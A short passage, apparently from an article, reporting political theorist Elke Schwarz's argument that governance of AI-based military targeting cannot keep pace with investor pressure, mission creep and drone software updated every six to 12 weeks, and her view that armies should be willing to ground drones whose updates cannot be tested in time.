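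The political theorist Elke Schwarz, writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, doubts that such governance can keep up. Investors want quick returns, and armies that own a targeting system tend to look for more uses for it, eventually using it to discover suspects as well as recognise known targets. She also cites a suggestion that drones need software updates every six to 12 weeks to remain effective, which at the faster rate would mean eight or nine versions a year. An army that couldn't test each version in time would have to fly an untested one, fly an outdated one, or ground the drone, and Schwarz wants armies to be willing to ground it.
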